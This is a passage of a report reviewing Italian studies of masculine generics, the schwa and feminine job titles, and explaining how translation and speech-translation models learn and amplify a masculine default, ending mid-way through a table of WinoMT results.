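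Paired forms and neutral wording both made readers significantly more willing to accept women than the masculine did. Safina concludes that paired forms work best and that neutral wording leaves a slight male bias. Paired forms may well work best, but the experiment provides little evidence for ranking them above neutral wording. The remaining gap after neutral wording was not significant, and the estimates of how much each form helped overlap widely (1.92 to 7.37 for paired forms, 1.37 to 5.84 for neutral wording). In the French study, by contrast, readers accepted men significantly more often than women after neutral wording.

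Half of the phrases in the neutral condition had a masculine noun, such as "il personale" (the staff), and half a feminine one, such as "la squadra" (the team). This difference had no significant effect on the answers. As defenders of the "formal" view of gender would expect, readers do not seem to treat the gender of a collective noun as information about the people in the group. However, they do seem to treat the gender of "i nuotatori" as such information, so the formal defence fails in that case.

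Safina also timed the "yes" answers. In theory, someone who reads "i camerieri" first imagines men and then needs extra time to fit women in. "Yes" answers were on average slowest for women after the masculine, but no difference between the forms was significant, and the statistical model did not reach a stable solution. Readers who accepted women after the masculine took 2.8 seconds on average, while those who rejected them took 3.0. Tibblin and colleagues did find significant differences in French, using 2,966 timed answers compared with Safina's 2,013. The Italian evidence for a male bias therefore comes from the answers readers gave, and their response times add no firm support.

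### Choosing a picture

In an earlier experiment, run by Safina in a laboratory in Naples in the summer of 2023, readers showed no male bias. The 44 participants read short texts about groups such as "tutti i contabili dell'azienda" (all the company's accountants), answered a question about who was doing something, and chose one of four pictures. The pictures showed a group of men, a group of women, a mixed group and an irrelevant scene. "Contabili" has the same form for women and men, so only the words around it marked gender. The alternatives to the masculine were slashed pairs ("tutti i/tutte le contabili") and neutral wording ("l'intero gruppo di contabili", the whole group of accountants).

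After the masculine, participants chose the mixed group 65% of the time and the men 12%. After slashed pairs, the figures were 68% and 8%, and after neutral wording, 56% and 21%. Safina describes the drop in mixed-group choices after neutral wording as weakly significant, but the thesis reports a p-value of 0.066, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The 65% is risky to cite in defence of the masculine because participants chose the all-women picture after the masculine about twice as often as the all-men picture, which no theory of Italian grammar predicts. Safina suggests that they had guessed the study's purpose. More than half felt close to the subject of gender-sensitive language, and some had taken part in Safina's previous study of it. They also saw all three forms, so they could notice the contrast. They had no time limit, and a few took 20 or even 50 seconds to answer.

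A third experiment was better disguised. Marenghi, Cardinaletti and Suozzi (2026), in *Inclusive Language in Italian*, asked 80 people aged 18 to 30 to help a university assess applicants. Participants read summaries of doctoral students' records, rated the students' preparation, experience and suitability, and then picked the photograph that matched the description. The ratings were a distraction. Each summary was 238 syllables long, and the gendered summaries of a single applicant marked the applicant's gender 15 times, in phrases such as "il candidato" (the candidate) and "si è laureato" (graduated).

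To choose the photographs, Marenghi and colleagues had 90 other Italians rate 24 faces from 1 (feminine) to 10 (masculine). Faces that scored in the middle stood for non-binary people. For the plural, participants chose among six groups of three: all men, all women, all non-binary, two men and a woman, two women and a man, or one of each.

For "il candidato", 80% of participants chose a man in one text and 69% in the other. The plural gave a less clear result:

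| Group chosen for "i candidati" | First text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| All men | 28.75% | 38.75% |
| Any mixed group | 56.25% | 42.5% |
| All women | 5% | 6.25% |
| All non-binary | 10% | 11.25% |

The all-male group was the most popular single choice, but the three mixed groups together drew more answers in both texts. It therefore did not have the majority that Marenghi and colleagues report in their discussion. Its share was still well above the one in six expected from random choice, and hardly anyone chose only women, so the results fit a masculine that includes women but is biased towards men.

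It is difficult to say how strongly readers associate the masculine with men. For a supposedly neutral plural, "i membri del gruppo di ricerca" (the members of the research group), readers chose the all-male group 25% of the time in one text and 11% in the other. Two texts per form are too few when results for the same wording differ that much. The order of the photographs may also have affected the results, since the all-male group came first in the text where readers chose it more often. Even the neutral phrase has a masculine article, because "membro" is always masculine.

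### Masculine nouns for one specific person

The masculine is most plausibly neutral in the plural, and much less plausibly so when it refers to a single, specific person. Ducoli, Giusti and Lebani (2024), three linguists at Ca' Foscari University in Venice, tested the singular case directly in *Districare gli stereotipi dal genere semantico in italiano*. They asked whether a masculine title such as "il presidente" can make readers think of a woman, and what readers do when the grammar gives no clue to the person's gender.

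The researchers chose 36 nouns that have one form for women and men, divided equally into stereotypically male, neutral and stereotypically female. To hide the gender completely, they put an adjective that begins with a vowel and ends in -e before each noun, as in "l'irremovibile giornalista" (the immovable journalist). In one experiment, 168 people read sentences with these phrases, and in the other, 104 people read the same sentences with a plain masculine article, as in "il giornalista". After each sentence, participants moved a slider from 0 (certainly a man) to 10 (certainly a woman). They also rated the person's age and education, so that gender did not stand out.

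With neutral phrases, the ratings followed the stereotype closely. Going from a job with a stereotype score of 0 to one with a score of 1 raised the rating by 6.19 points (standard error 0.46). With the masculine article, the same change raised it by only 1.04 points (standard error 0.21). The two fitted lines give approximately these ratings:

| Job | Stereotype score | Neutral phrase | Masculine article |
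|---|---|---|---|
| camionista (lorry driver) | 0.15 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| giornalista (journalist) | 0.48 | 4.7 | 1.8 |
| badante (care worker) | 0.88 | 7.2 | 2.2 |

Even for a job that readers strongly associate with women, the masculine article made them think of a man. The score for "cartomante" (fortune teller) fell from 7.3 to about 2.5. Prestige made no real difference either. "Il presidente" came out only slightly less male than "il gommista" (tyre fitter), even though some Italians use "il presidente" or "il ministro" for women, which might have taught readers that these titles fit both sexes. A newspaper that calls an unfamiliar woman "il presidente" without a name or other clue will leave most readers thinking of a man.

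We can learn little from these results about how people understand "i giornalisti". A listener who hears "il giornalista" can reasonably conclude that the journalist is a man, because a woman would be "la giornalista", but the masculine plural is also the usual form for a mixed group. Ducoli and colleagues also did not test the generic masculine ("il candidato deve..."). Their experiment is strong evidence about the incongruous masculine, which is the weakest part of the defenders' case.

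Ducoli and colleagues found that when a phrase doesn't specify gender, readers infer it from their beliefs about the job. This matters for choosing a remedy, because many guidelines recommend neutral wording on the assumption that readers will then imagine no gender. An advert for "personale" (staff) to drive lorries will probably still make people think of men. For jobs like that, "camionisti e camioniste" (male and female lorry drivers) might work better, because it shows that women do the job too.

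However, Ducoli and colleagues go too far when they conclude that neutral wording does not counter inequality. On average, the masculine article lowered the ratings by about three points on the ten-point scale, and the neutral phrases avoided that drop. Neutral wording therefore removed the bias caused by grammar but left the bias caused by the stereotype. It is also debatable whether the stereotype is a bias at all, because much of it is roughly accurate knowledge of who does which job in Italy. For 18 of the occupations, the researchers compared the ratings with the actual share of women and found a correlation of 0.72.

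Such knowledge can also change. When "presidente" appeared with a neutral phrase, readers rated it as considerably more female than its 2014 score of 0.23 would suggest. Ducoli and colleagues connect this to the women who have since presided over the Chamber of Deputies, the Senate, the European Commission and the Italian government. Nobody had measured the adjectives' associations beforehand, so the adjectives may have affected some other ratings. For instance, readers rated "paracadutista" (parachutist), which came with "amabile" (lovable) and "inconsolabile" (inconsolable), as more female than expected.

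### How readers interpret the schwa

In Safina's sentence test, the schwa was the only form after which readers accepted women slightly more often than men. Safina says that it eliminated the male bias, which is true in a narrow sense, but it did so mainly by making readers less willing to accept men. In a direct comparison with the masculine, the schwa significantly lowered acceptance of men, from 93% to 79%, while the rise in acceptance of women, from 74% to 83%, was not significant.

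The participants knew what the schwa was for, so ignorance probably doesn't explain the result. Safina offers two other explanations. Some readers may dislike the schwa and reject any sentence that contains it. In one version of the analysis, people with positive attitudes to gender-sensitive language were somewhat more likely to answer "yes" after the schwa. Other readers may think the schwa refers only to non-binary people, in which case neither "several women" nor "several men" is a good continuation.

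Participants' choices of photographs in the 2026 experiment support the second explanation. Marenghi and colleagues found that 42.5% of participants in one text and 43.75% in the other matched the plural "lə candidatə" to a group made up entirely of non-binary people. Only 30% and 36.25% chose a mixed group of any kind. Just 7.5% in each text chose the group with one man, one woman and one non-binary person, which is what many supporters of the schwa have in mind. A writer who uses "lə candidatə" to include everybody may therefore lead many readers to picture a group without men or women.

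The results were different for the singular "lə candidatə", which more participants matched with a woman (52.5% and 42.5%) than with a non-binary person (38.75% and 32.5%). The photographs make this hard to interpret. Participants also chose the all-non-binary group for the feminine plural "le candidate" nearly 30% of the time, which suggests that many of them saw some of the supposedly non-binary faces as women. When Marenghi and colleagues repeated the task with written labels instead of photographs, a clear majority chose "non-binary" for the schwa. "Female" was still the most common of the other answers, possibly because "lə" looks more like the feminine articles "la" and "le" than like "il".

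Neither experiment shows whether the schwa slows readers down. In the singular, participants took longest with the schwa, averaging 70 seconds against 60 for the masculine and 54 for the feminine. In the plural, answers were slightly fastest with the schwa. Each answer took about a minute, so these times include much more than reading the ending.

The noun may also affect how well the schwa works. Some linguists call forms like "nuotatorə" a "masked masculine", because they keep the masculine -tor- where the feminine has -tric- ("nuotatrice"). Nine of Safina's 22 nouns were of this type, and their results did not differ significantly from those of the other nouns. But when 121 Italian speakers rated single written nouns, the schwa appeared to have no effect on "direttorə" (director) or on strongly stereotyped nouns such as "casalingə" (homemaker). With other nouns, it weakened the association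 with women or men without removing it. It was even less effective for the 75 people who heard the nouns instead.

Marenghi's participants were divided in their opinions as well as their interpretations. They were young, and most supported changing the language, but equal shares (42.5% each) agreed and disagreed that the schwa is appropriate for a group of men, women and non-binary people. More of them wanted to keep the masculine plural for such groups, because it is quicker, than wanted to drop it (42.5% against 36.25%). Still, 62.5% said they would be willing to begin an email to a mixed group with "carə studentə" (dear students), so some were apparently prepared to use a form they doubted was right.

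### Job titles and status

Feminine titles can make women more visible, but some women avoid them because they fear sounding less important. In *Shielding Women Against Status Loss*, Merkel, Maass and Frommelt (2012) examined whether this fear is justified. They compared descriptions of a woman lawyer as "avvocato" (the masculine), "avvocatessa" (the traditional feminine) and "avvocata" (the newer feminine).

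People attributed lower status to a woman described with the suffix -essa than to one described with the masculine. The newer feminine did not have the same effect. In the doctoral thesis *The two faces of gender-fair language*, Merkel (2013) concluded that symmetrical feminine forms, which match the masculine in structure as "avvocata" matches "avvocato", may protect women from both invisibility and loss of status.

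This partly supports women who prefer a masculine title. Their worry was well founded for "avvocatessa", but it is a reason to choose "avvocata" rather than give up the feminine. The Accademia della Crusca also recommends "avvocata", on grammatical grounds. The finding may not apply to every noun in -essa, since some, like "professoressa" and "studentessa", have no established feminine alternative. The research is also well over a decade old, and "avvocata" was less familiar then than it is now. Opinion on the masculine title was still split in the 2026 study, where 43.75% of participants said it was sexist to call a woman named Serena "un avvocato" and the same share said it was not.

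Paired forms may have a different drawback. Horvath, Merkel and colleagues (2015), in *Does Gender-Fair Language Pay Off?*, tested 391 Italian and German speakers on descriptions of professions, some in the masculine and some in paired forms. The pairs reduced the male bias and made women more visible. They also led participants to estimate lower salaries for typically female professions, although they did not change how competent or prestigious the professions seemed. Perhaps the feminine noun reminded people that women do these jobs and that such jobs pay badly. If so, the lower estimates reflect the labour market more than contempt for the feminine, but they would still be unwelcome to a profession trying to negotiate better pay.

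Merkel concludes from findings like these that policy makers should check which forms help women without harming their standing before recommending any. Based on the Italian evidence so far, the newer feminine titles meet that standard better than titles ending in -essa.

### From the laboratory to everyday reading

All these experiments measured responses within moments of reading. Safina's online test took 14 minutes on average and the ratings by Ducoli and colleagues about 20, and neither study retested its participants later. The effects could fade or grow as people get used to a form. This uncertainty matters most for the schwa, because part of the resistance to it may come from its novelty. Readers who saw it every day might stop noticing it or settle on one of its meanings.

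These studies also didn't measure the behaviour that the political argument is about, since no one in them voted, applied for a job or chose an employee. Safina suggests testing whether the schwa in job advertisements makes trans and non-binary people feel included. A study of that kind that counted actual applications would come much closer to measuring that behaviour.

The participants were not typical Italians either. Most of those in the 2026 experiment came from Emilia-Romagna, and women made up nearly three quarters of one of Ducoli and colleagues' samples and more than three quarters of the other. Safina's online sample is the best of them because it had a balance of men and women and a range of attitudes. This is another reason to give Safina's results the most weight.

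Researchers wrote every sentence in these experiments, and in the two best-controlled ones each reader saw a single form throughout. Machine translations are often less consistent and may switch between feminine and masculine within a paragraph, which could change how people read the masculine. In a 2008 experiment in French, which Safina cites, Gygax and Gabriel found that readers were more likely to take the masculine to mean only men when feminine forms appeared in the same text. If Italians react in the same way, a translation that makes the nurses feminine and the doctors masculine could make readers more likely to picture the doctors as men than a text written entirely in the masculine would.

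## How the masculine passes from Italian text into models

Language models and translation systems learn from Italian that people wrote, so they can acquire a bias toward the masculine without anyone intending it. How strong this bias is depends on how common masculine forms are in the texts and on how the model turns what it has learned into output.

### Masculine generics in university documents

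GFL-it is a collection of 35 documents from the University of Brescia, including web pages, reports and forms. Frenda and colleagues divided them into about 2,170 short texts. Five paid experts then marked every passage with an overextended, generic or incongruous use of gender. They marked 4,311 passages in 1,215 of the texts (56%).

| Class | Marked passages | Share of the 4,311 |
|---|---|---|
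| Overextended ("i cittadini" for a mixed group) | 3,772 | 87% |
| Generic ("il candidato" for an unknown person) | 597 | 14% |
| Incongruous ("il professore Maria Rossi") | 31 | 0.7% |

The three classes add up to 4,400 because the annotators put some passages in two of them. The classes also cover feminine forms for mixed groups or unknown people, but these are rare.

Rosola and colleagues designed the method and first applied it to 13 of the documents. Under each sentence, the annotators saw any of its words that appeared in a list of job titles the researchers had adapted from Alma Sabatini's. The annotators marked the passages that needed changing, chose a class for each and wrote at least one alternative. For example, "gli iscritti" (the enrolled, masculine) could become "le persone iscritte" (the enrolled people).

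The number of marked passages differs from the number of masculine phrases because a marked passage includes everything that has to change for a particular rewording. Two annotators can therefore agree about the problem and still mark different words. In one sentence that mentions foreign students, students from Brescia, and students and teachers from other countries, the five annotators marked seven different stretches. Some chose "studenti stranieri" (foreign students) and others only "stranieri". For this reason Rosola and colleagues did not calculate how well the annotators agreed. Their count for the first 13 documents also includes 34 incongruous passages, more than the 31 in all of GFL-it, so the counting method must have changed. The totals are rough, but the order of the three classes is clear.

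University paperwork is not typical Italian. It deals mostly with categories of people, such as students, teachers and candidates, which explains why plurals for mixed groups dominate. It names few individual women, so there are few places where a woman could be given a masculine title. It also contains few sentences in which people talk about themselves, although these cause much of the difficulty in translating from English. Because the annotators did not count feminine or neutral forms, we can't use GFL-it to calculate what share of all references to people is masculine.

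### Newspapers and job advertisements

Newspapers name many more individuals, and their mix of masculine forms is different. In *Fine-grained Sexism Detection in Italian Newspapers*, Manzi, Weber-Genzel and Plank labelled 469 articles that La Repubblica, La Stampa and Corriere della Sera published in October 2015. They found 89 masculine job titles used for particular women, the most common of their 14 categories, and 64 masculine generics.

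The second figure is low because Manzi and colleagues left out most masculine generics. They did not count phrases like "i giornalisti italiani" (Italian journalists) or "un sindaco" (a mayor, in general), which they describe as the most frequent kind, because pairing all of them might make an article hard to read. They did count "uomo" (man) in the sense of human being, as in "diritti dell'uomo" (human rights). Only one person labelled the articles. The published counts also leave out correct feminine titles, so we can't tell whether the 89 masculine titles were most of the titles women received or only a small part.

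Cassotti, Iovine and colleagues (2021) did a much larger count to measure trends over time. In *Emerging Trends in Gender-Specific Occupational Titles in Italian Newspapers*, they searched 3.5 billion words and punctuation marks from La Stampa and L'Unità, covering 1948 to 2005. For each job title and year, they compared how often the feminine singular and the masculine singular appeared, then fitted a straight line to the yearly results. They ignored plurals because the masculine plural is the usual form for mixed groups.

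Among the titles with a clear trend, 22 moved towards the feminine and 11 towards the masculine. "Direttrice" (director), "ispettrice" (inspector) and "scienziata" (scientist) became more common relative to their masculine forms. "Infermiera" (nurse) became less common relative to "infermiere", which fits the opening of the profession to men in 1971. "Direttrice" may have become more common because more women were directors, or because journalists stopped calling women directors "direttore", and the counts combine the two effects. A model trained on an archive like this one learns from both effects together, and from decades of older usage along with the newer.

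Bachis and Mondani (2024), in *A dieci anni da Donne, grammatica e media*, examined newspapers and television news ten years after Cecilia Robustelli wrote a guide for journalists. According to a summary in Perra (2026), *Gender fair strategies in job advertisements in Italy*, journalists largely followed the guide's advice on women's names and positions but still used the masculine generic for groups very often, even where they could easily have avoided it.

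Newspapers also mix genders for a single woman, as they did with Letizia Moratti. Perra quotes a 2019 article in La Repubblica that calls the judge Matilde Betti "la giudice" (feminine), then "il magistrato" (masculine), then "relatrice" (speaker, feminine). A model trained on such sentences learns from examples of mixed agreement as well as examples that follow the rule. Writers also use the masculine for women in less prestigious jobs. Bienati, in *Perché a volte usiamo il maschile al posto del femminile*, found that Italian students wrote "operaio" (worker) and "impiegato" (office worker) for women, although "operaia" and "impiegata" are ordinary words.

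Perra collected 240 job advertisements from Indeed in April and May 2024, for jobs in Milan, Rome and Naples. At least one masculine form appeared in 128 of them (53%). Neutral nouns such as "figura" (figure) or "risorsa" (resource) appeared in 135 according to Perra's text and 160 according to the accompanying table. Only 12 advertisements gave both the masculine and feminine forms in full, as in "operatore/operatrice", while 62 used a shortened pair such as "impiegato/a". As in university statutes, writers may use the neutral nouns more from habit than to avoid the masculine, but the nouns still affect what a model learns. Training data with many job advertisements would give it more neutral examples than data with many newspapers.

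### The masculine share in translation data

For a translation system, what matters most is the gender of the words in the Italian half of its training data. Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, measured this for MuST-C, a collection of TED talks with translations. They took words that speakers had used about themselves in a separate set of test recordings, and counted each word's masculine and feminine forms throughout the training data. For "become", the calculation is:

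masculine share = occurrences of "diventato" ÷ (occurrences of "diventato" + occurrences of "diventata")

The share was 57% for "diventato" and averaged 68% over all the Italian words. The figures for French and Spanish were similar (68% to 72%).

The masculine share of 68% is a share of word forms, so it doesn't mean that 68% of the people in the talks were men. "Diventato" also occurs in generic masculines and in sentences about things, such as "il problema è diventato serio" (the problem has become serious), where it agrees with the masculine noun "problema".

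The distinction matters because masculine generics can create an imbalance on their own. Suppose a collection of translations mentions 100 students, of whom 35 are men, 30 are women and 35 are of unspecified gender. If the translators follow the usual convention, they use the masculine "studente" for the 35 unspecified students. The masculine form then accounts for 70% of the students, although the collection identifies almost as many women as men. A model that learns only from the word forms cannot distinguish the 35 men from the 35 unspecified students.

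Even labelled examples may not be enough to teach a model when a masculine title refers to a woman. Manzi and colleagues trained a model on their newspaper articles to find such titles. It learned to associate the category with prestigious jobs but not with the person's gender, so it flagged "il ministro dell'Economia Pier Carlo Padoan", who is a man. Only 31% of its flags were correct. Manzi and colleagues suspect that the model had seen too few examples of the proper feminine titles. The 89 labelled cases may also have been too few to learn from.

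### How a model chooses an ending

A model writes a sentence piece by piece, where a piece can be a whole word or part of one. "I have become a student", an example from Conti and colleagues, is an ambiguous source. A translation system would handle it roughly like this, with invented probabilities:

1. The system converts the English sentence into numbers that represent its meaning and structure.
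2. It gives every piece in its vocabulary a probability of coming first in the Italian, and picks "Sono".
3. It calculates new probabilities for what follows "Sono". "Diventato" gets 0.7 and "diventata" gets 0.3.
4. It picks one of them, say "diventato".
5. It calculates the next probabilities from the English and from "Sono diventato". "Uno studente" is now far more likely than "una studentessa", because words that refer to one person nearly always agree in the texts it learned from.

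In this sentence, the system chooses a gender at the participle, before it translates "student". Later words about the speaker then tend to match that gender. But agreement is also a matter of probability for a model, so translations sometimes switch gender halfway.

The figure of 0.7 comes from training. During training, the system predicts the next piece of a real translation, and an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers to make the piece that actually came next more probable. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct piece. If the correct form is masculine in 70% of otherwise indistinguishable cases, and the model gives the masculine a probability p, its average error is:

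−0.7 × ln(p) − 0.3 × ln(1 − p)

The error is lowest at p = 0.7, where it is 0.61, compared with 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 0.76 at p = 0.9. Training therefore pushes an ideal model towards the true proportion and penalises it for exaggerating. Real models only approximate this, because they have limited data and must share what they learn across many words.

### From 70% to 100%

Amplification means a model's output is more skewed towards one gender than the text it learned from. It can happen even when the model has learned the proportions perfectly.

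Suppose 70% of the training translations of "the student" are masculine, and the model correctly gives the masculine a probability of 0.7. If the system always chooses the most likely form, 100% of its translations of "the student" will be masculine. Translation systems normally work in roughly this way, by searching for the most likely sentence as a whole.

A system can instead sample, which means picking at random according to the probabilities. It would then write the masculine about 70 times in 100, matching the training text. Chatbots often sample, but many use a setting called temperature to favour likely pieces. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and lower values increase the differences between them. At 0.5, the model squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, so the masculine gets 0.49 ÷ (0.49 + 0.09), or 84%.

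| Masculine share in training text | Output if the system takes the likeliest form | Output with plain sampling | Output with sampling at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100% | 90% | 99% |
| 70% | 100% | 70% | 84% |
| 55% | 100% | 55% | 60% |
| 30% | 0% | 30% | 16% |

The same mechanism can also favour the feminine. If 70% of the training translations of "the nurse" are feminine, a system that always picks the most likely form will translate every nurse as feminine. Amplification favours whichever form is in the majority, which for most words is the masculine.

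Sampling is a poor remedy for an individual user. It makes the overall proportions less extreme, but a woman who translates one sentence about herself still has a 70% chance of getting the masculine, and she can't predict which gender she will get. Sampling can also make a text inconsistent. If a system translates three sentences about the same student separately, the probability that all three have the same gender is 0.7³ + 0.3³, or 37%. A system that translates the sentences together would be more consistent, because its earlier choices influence the later ones.

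### An experiment with speech translation

In ordinary text translation, it is hard to separate the effect of the model's tendencies from the effect of the English wording. Speech gives researchers another way to study the problem, because a recording of "I have become a student" includes the speaker's voice even though the words do not reveal a gender. Conti and colleagues, most of them at the Fondazione Bruno Kessler in Trento, used speech to study systems that translate spoken English directly into written Spanish, French or Italian.

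Conti and colleagues tested a Transformer model from 2020 that translates into several languages, and Conformer models from 2024, one for each language. None of these was among the best speech translation systems available in 2025. Conti and colleagues chose them because they were trained only on MuST-C, which is public, so the researchers could compare the models' behaviour with their training data. Developers of larger systems rarely publish their training data.

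The test recordings came from MuST-SHE, a collection of real speech in which the correct Italian form follows the gender the speaker identifies with. The analysis covers only words about the speaker for which the system produced one of the two expected forms. That left 357 Italian words for the Transformer and 309 for the Conformer.

| System | Correct when the speaker's form is feminine | Correct when the speaker's form is masculine |
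|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 77.09% | 94.40% |
| Conformer | 46.38% | 75.76% |

Both systems chose the correct gender more often for men than for women, and the Conformer gave women the masculine more often than the feminine. It wrote the masculine for 54% of the women's words and 76% of the men's, while the Transformer did so for 23% and 94%. These gaps show that both systems made some use of the speaker's voice, since a system that ignored it would write the masculine equally often for women and men, apart from differences in what they said.

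#### Training frequencies and the system's own preference

Conti and colleagues first tested whether the systems simply wrote each word in the gender that was more common in the training data, and found that they did not. The Transformer produced 152 feminine words in Italian, and for 140 of them (92%) the masculine form was more common in training. Of its 205 masculine words, 192 were in the more common form, which is expected because the masculine is more common for nearly every word.

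Conti and colleagues conclude from this that the systems do not copy the frequencies of individual words, but learn that the masculine is more common in general. The evidence for the first claim is weaker than it looks, because the systems could also use the speaker's voice. A system that had memorised every word's frequency could still write "diventata" when the voice suggested a woman. The comparison shows that training frequencies do not fully determine the final output, but it doesn't show that the systems failed to learn them.

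In these systems, an encoder processes the sound, and a decoder writes the translation using the encoder's results and the words already written. In the next test, Conti and colleagues removed the voice by replacing the encoder's results with zeros, then measured the probabilities that the decoder gave to the forms in each pair. In Italian, the Transformer's decoder gave the masculine an average probability of 0.73, and the Conformer's gave it 0.64.

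Since the masculine share in training was 0.68, there was slight amplification in the Transformer and none in the Conformer. Conti and colleagues write that the decoder "reflects and amplifies" the masculine skew, which is true only of the Transformer. These are average probabilities, however, and a system that takes the likeliest form will be more skewed than its probabilities. The counts they publish make it possible to calculate by how much:

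| Italian words about the speaker | Transformer | Conformer |
|---|---|---|
| Average masculine share in training data | 68% | 68% |
| Words whose masculine form was more common in training | 93% | 92% |
| Average probability of the masculine, without the voice | 73% | 64% |
| Words for which the masculine was likelier, without the voice | 84% | 68% |
| Words that the full system wrote in the masculine | 57% | 62% |

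The first two rows show the mechanism of the invented example in real data. The masculine made up 68% of the forms on average, but a program that always wrote each word in its more common form would use the masculine over 90% of the time. The decoders were less extreme. The Transformer's decoder would have written the masculine for 84% of the words if it had always taken the likelier of the two forms. This figure may understate the decoder's preference for the masculine, because it still had the earlier words of the translation. If one of those was feminine because of the speaker's voice, agreement would make the next one more likely to be feminine too.

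The last row shows that for 106 of the 152 words the Transformer wrote in the feminine, its decoder would have given the masculine a higher probability without the voice. For "diventata", for example, the masculine share in training was 57%. The decoder alone gave the masculine a probability of 0.85, but the full system, with the voice, gave the feminine 0.99.

The Transformer, which had the stronger masculine preference, was therefore more accurate for women. The Conformer's preference was weaker, but its output followed that preference more closely (a correlation of 0.62, compared with 0.47 for the Transformer). How often a model gets a woman's gender wrong depends on both the strength of its masculine preference and how well it uses the evidence in its input.

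#### Finding the evidence in the recording

To locate that evidence, Conti and colleagues used spectrograms, which show how strong each frequency in a sound is at each moment. They repeatedly hid small random regions of the spectrogram and recorded how the balance between the two forms changed, which gave every region a score. They then hid only the highest-scoring regions, between 1% and 20% of the total, to see whether the system would change its answer.

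In Italian, the Transformer changed the gender of 37% of its words and the Conformer 43%. The Transformer changed 52.2% of feminine words to the masculine but only 21.1% of masculine words to the feminine. The Conformer's figures were closer, at 44.7% and 41.3%. So the Transformer needs evidence to produce the feminine and often produces the masculine without it, as one would expect of a default. Most words kept their gender, and the method can't explain those cases.

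"I" was the highest-scoring English word in 46.2% of the Italian cases where the Transformer changed its answer. Words referring to the speaker, such as "I", "I'm" and "my", together accounted for 53.8%, compared with only 19.5% for the Conformer. "I" has no gender in English, but in a recording it carries the speaker's voice. The Transformer, which was the better system, had apparently learned to connect a word like "diventata" with the "I" it refers to, much as a text translator can use "she" to choose a feminine ending.

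The highest scores were between 350 and 2,500 hertz, above the pitch range, where the resonances of the mouth and throat distinguish one vowel from another and also differ between women's and men's voices. Researchers had assumed that such systems rely on pitch, because women's voices are higher on average. Pitch may still contribute, since almost every change in the answer involved hiding part of the pitch range.

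Conti and colleagues do not recommend that systems infer gender from voices. Doing so would misgender people whose voices do not match expectations, including some trans people, and the experiment considered only masculine and feminine forms. The experiment is useful because it shows how a system behaves with and without evidence of gender.

A text translator given "I have become a student" has no access to the speaker's voice, so it relies on the rest of the text and on its learned preference. The decoder without a voice is therefore a reasonable but rough model of the masculine default in text translation. The two systems are small by 2026 standards, and Conti and colleagues did not test large language models.

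### Separating causes from correlations

Masculine forms are more common in the training data, and the decoders are biased toward them, but this is a correlation. To show that the imbalance in the data causes the bias, researchers would have to train the same system twice, on texts that differ only in their share of masculine forms, and compare the results. Conti and colleagues changed the recordings rather than the training data, so their causal evidence is about what makes a system depart from the masculine, not how it became biased toward it.

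The training data must still be a large part of the explanation. A model starts with no information about Italian gender, so any later preference comes from its data or from how its developers built and trained it. The design seems to matter too, because the two systems' preferences differed by nine percentage points even though the masculine share of their training data was the same. However, the Transformer had also been trained to translate into other languages, so the network's design may not explain the whole difference.

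Conti and colleagues argue that adding more feminine examples to the training data may not be enough to remove the bias. The arithmetic supports them. If new examples lower the masculine share of a word from 70% to 55%, a system that always picks the most likely form will produce as many masculines as before. It switches to the feminine only when the masculine share falls below half, and then it does so entirely. More feminine examples might still help indirectly, because they could teach a system to recognise the clues that a word should be feminine, which the Conformer did badly.

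It is also uncertain how much of the imbalance comes from masculine generics. GFL-it shows that they are plentiful in one university's documents, but the 68% in MuST-C combines them with references to men and to things. To separate them, someone would have to label the translation data as the Brescia annotators labelled theirs, recording whom each masculine form refers to. If most of the forms refer to men, the imbalance comes mainly from who gives talks and appears in the news, and rewording the generics would change little. If many are generics, the writing conventions that the Accademia della Crusca defends directly affect what models learn.

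Another possible cause is the way systems split words. They usually keep common words whole and build rarer ones from pieces. "Professore" might be a single piece, for instance, while "professoressa" needs two, "professor" and "essa". The probability of a word is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, so each extra piece gives an imperfect model another chance to go wrong. A perfectly trained model would arrive at the right product however the word was divided.

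Conti and colleagues mention a 2022 study by Savoldi and others of how different ways of splitting words affect gender in speech translation. The study is now mostly of historical interest because its systems were much smaller than current models and learned from far less text. It also illustrates why the effect of splitting is generally hard to isolate. Feminine job titles are often rarer than masculine ones, and rarity by itself leads both to more splitting and to a lower probability, so the two could occur together even if splitting did no harm. To test whether splitting does harm, researchers would have to train otherwise identical systems on the same text, splitting the same feminine words differently in each.

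## Tests of translation from English into Italian

If an English text shows that a person is a woman, using masculine Italian forms for her is an error. If the text is ambiguous, the masculine is acceptable Italian, and a masculine default is visible only as a pattern over many sentences. Translation tests measure such errors, masculine defaults, or both. Some use sentences that researchers wrote so they could change one word at a time. Others use real speech, which is messier but closer to what people translate.

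### A profession and a pronoun

*Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) introduced WinoMT, the best-known set of constructed sentences, which combines two earlier English collections. One of its sentences is "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation." "Her" can only sensibly mean the doctor, so an Italian translation should have "la dottoressa". The test ignores the nurse's gender, which the sentence doesn't specify.

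WinoMT has 3,888 sentences, of which 1,826 are about a man, 1,822 about a woman and 240 about someone with a neutral pronoun. It pairs each gender equally often with jobs that fit the stereotype and jobs that do not, according to US employment statistics. The scoring is automatic:

1. The system under test translates every sentence.
2. An alignment program finds the Italian word that corresponds to the English profession, for example "dottoressa" for "doctor".
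3. A grammar analyser works out the gender of the Italian word, and the test compares it with the English pronoun.

Stanovsky and colleagues tried four commercial services. These were the results for Italian:

| Service (2019) | Correct gender | Gap between men and women | Gap between stereotypical and other jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 39.6% | 32.9 | 21.5 |
| Microsoft Translator | 39.8% | 39.8 | 17.0 |
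| Amazon Translate | 42.4% | 27.8 | 18.5 |
| SYSTRAN | 38.9% | 47.5 | 9.4 |

The gaps are differences in F1 score. For women, this score combines the share of women the system translated with feminine forms and the share of its feminine forms that referred to women. All four services did better on men and on stereotypical jobs. Google did much better in French (63.6% correct) and Spanish (53.1%) than in Italian. The figures are seven years old and now mainly of historical interest.

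In *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, a group at Tilburg University ran the same test on newer models. Llama2 is a general-purpose language model that Meta released in 2023. TowerBase is Llama2 with extra training on multilingual text and translations, and TowerInstruct is TowerBase with further training on translation instructions. All three have 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small for 2026.

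| Correct gender in Italian | Llama2 | TowerBase | TowerInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All men | 80.8% | 78.4% | 72.9% |
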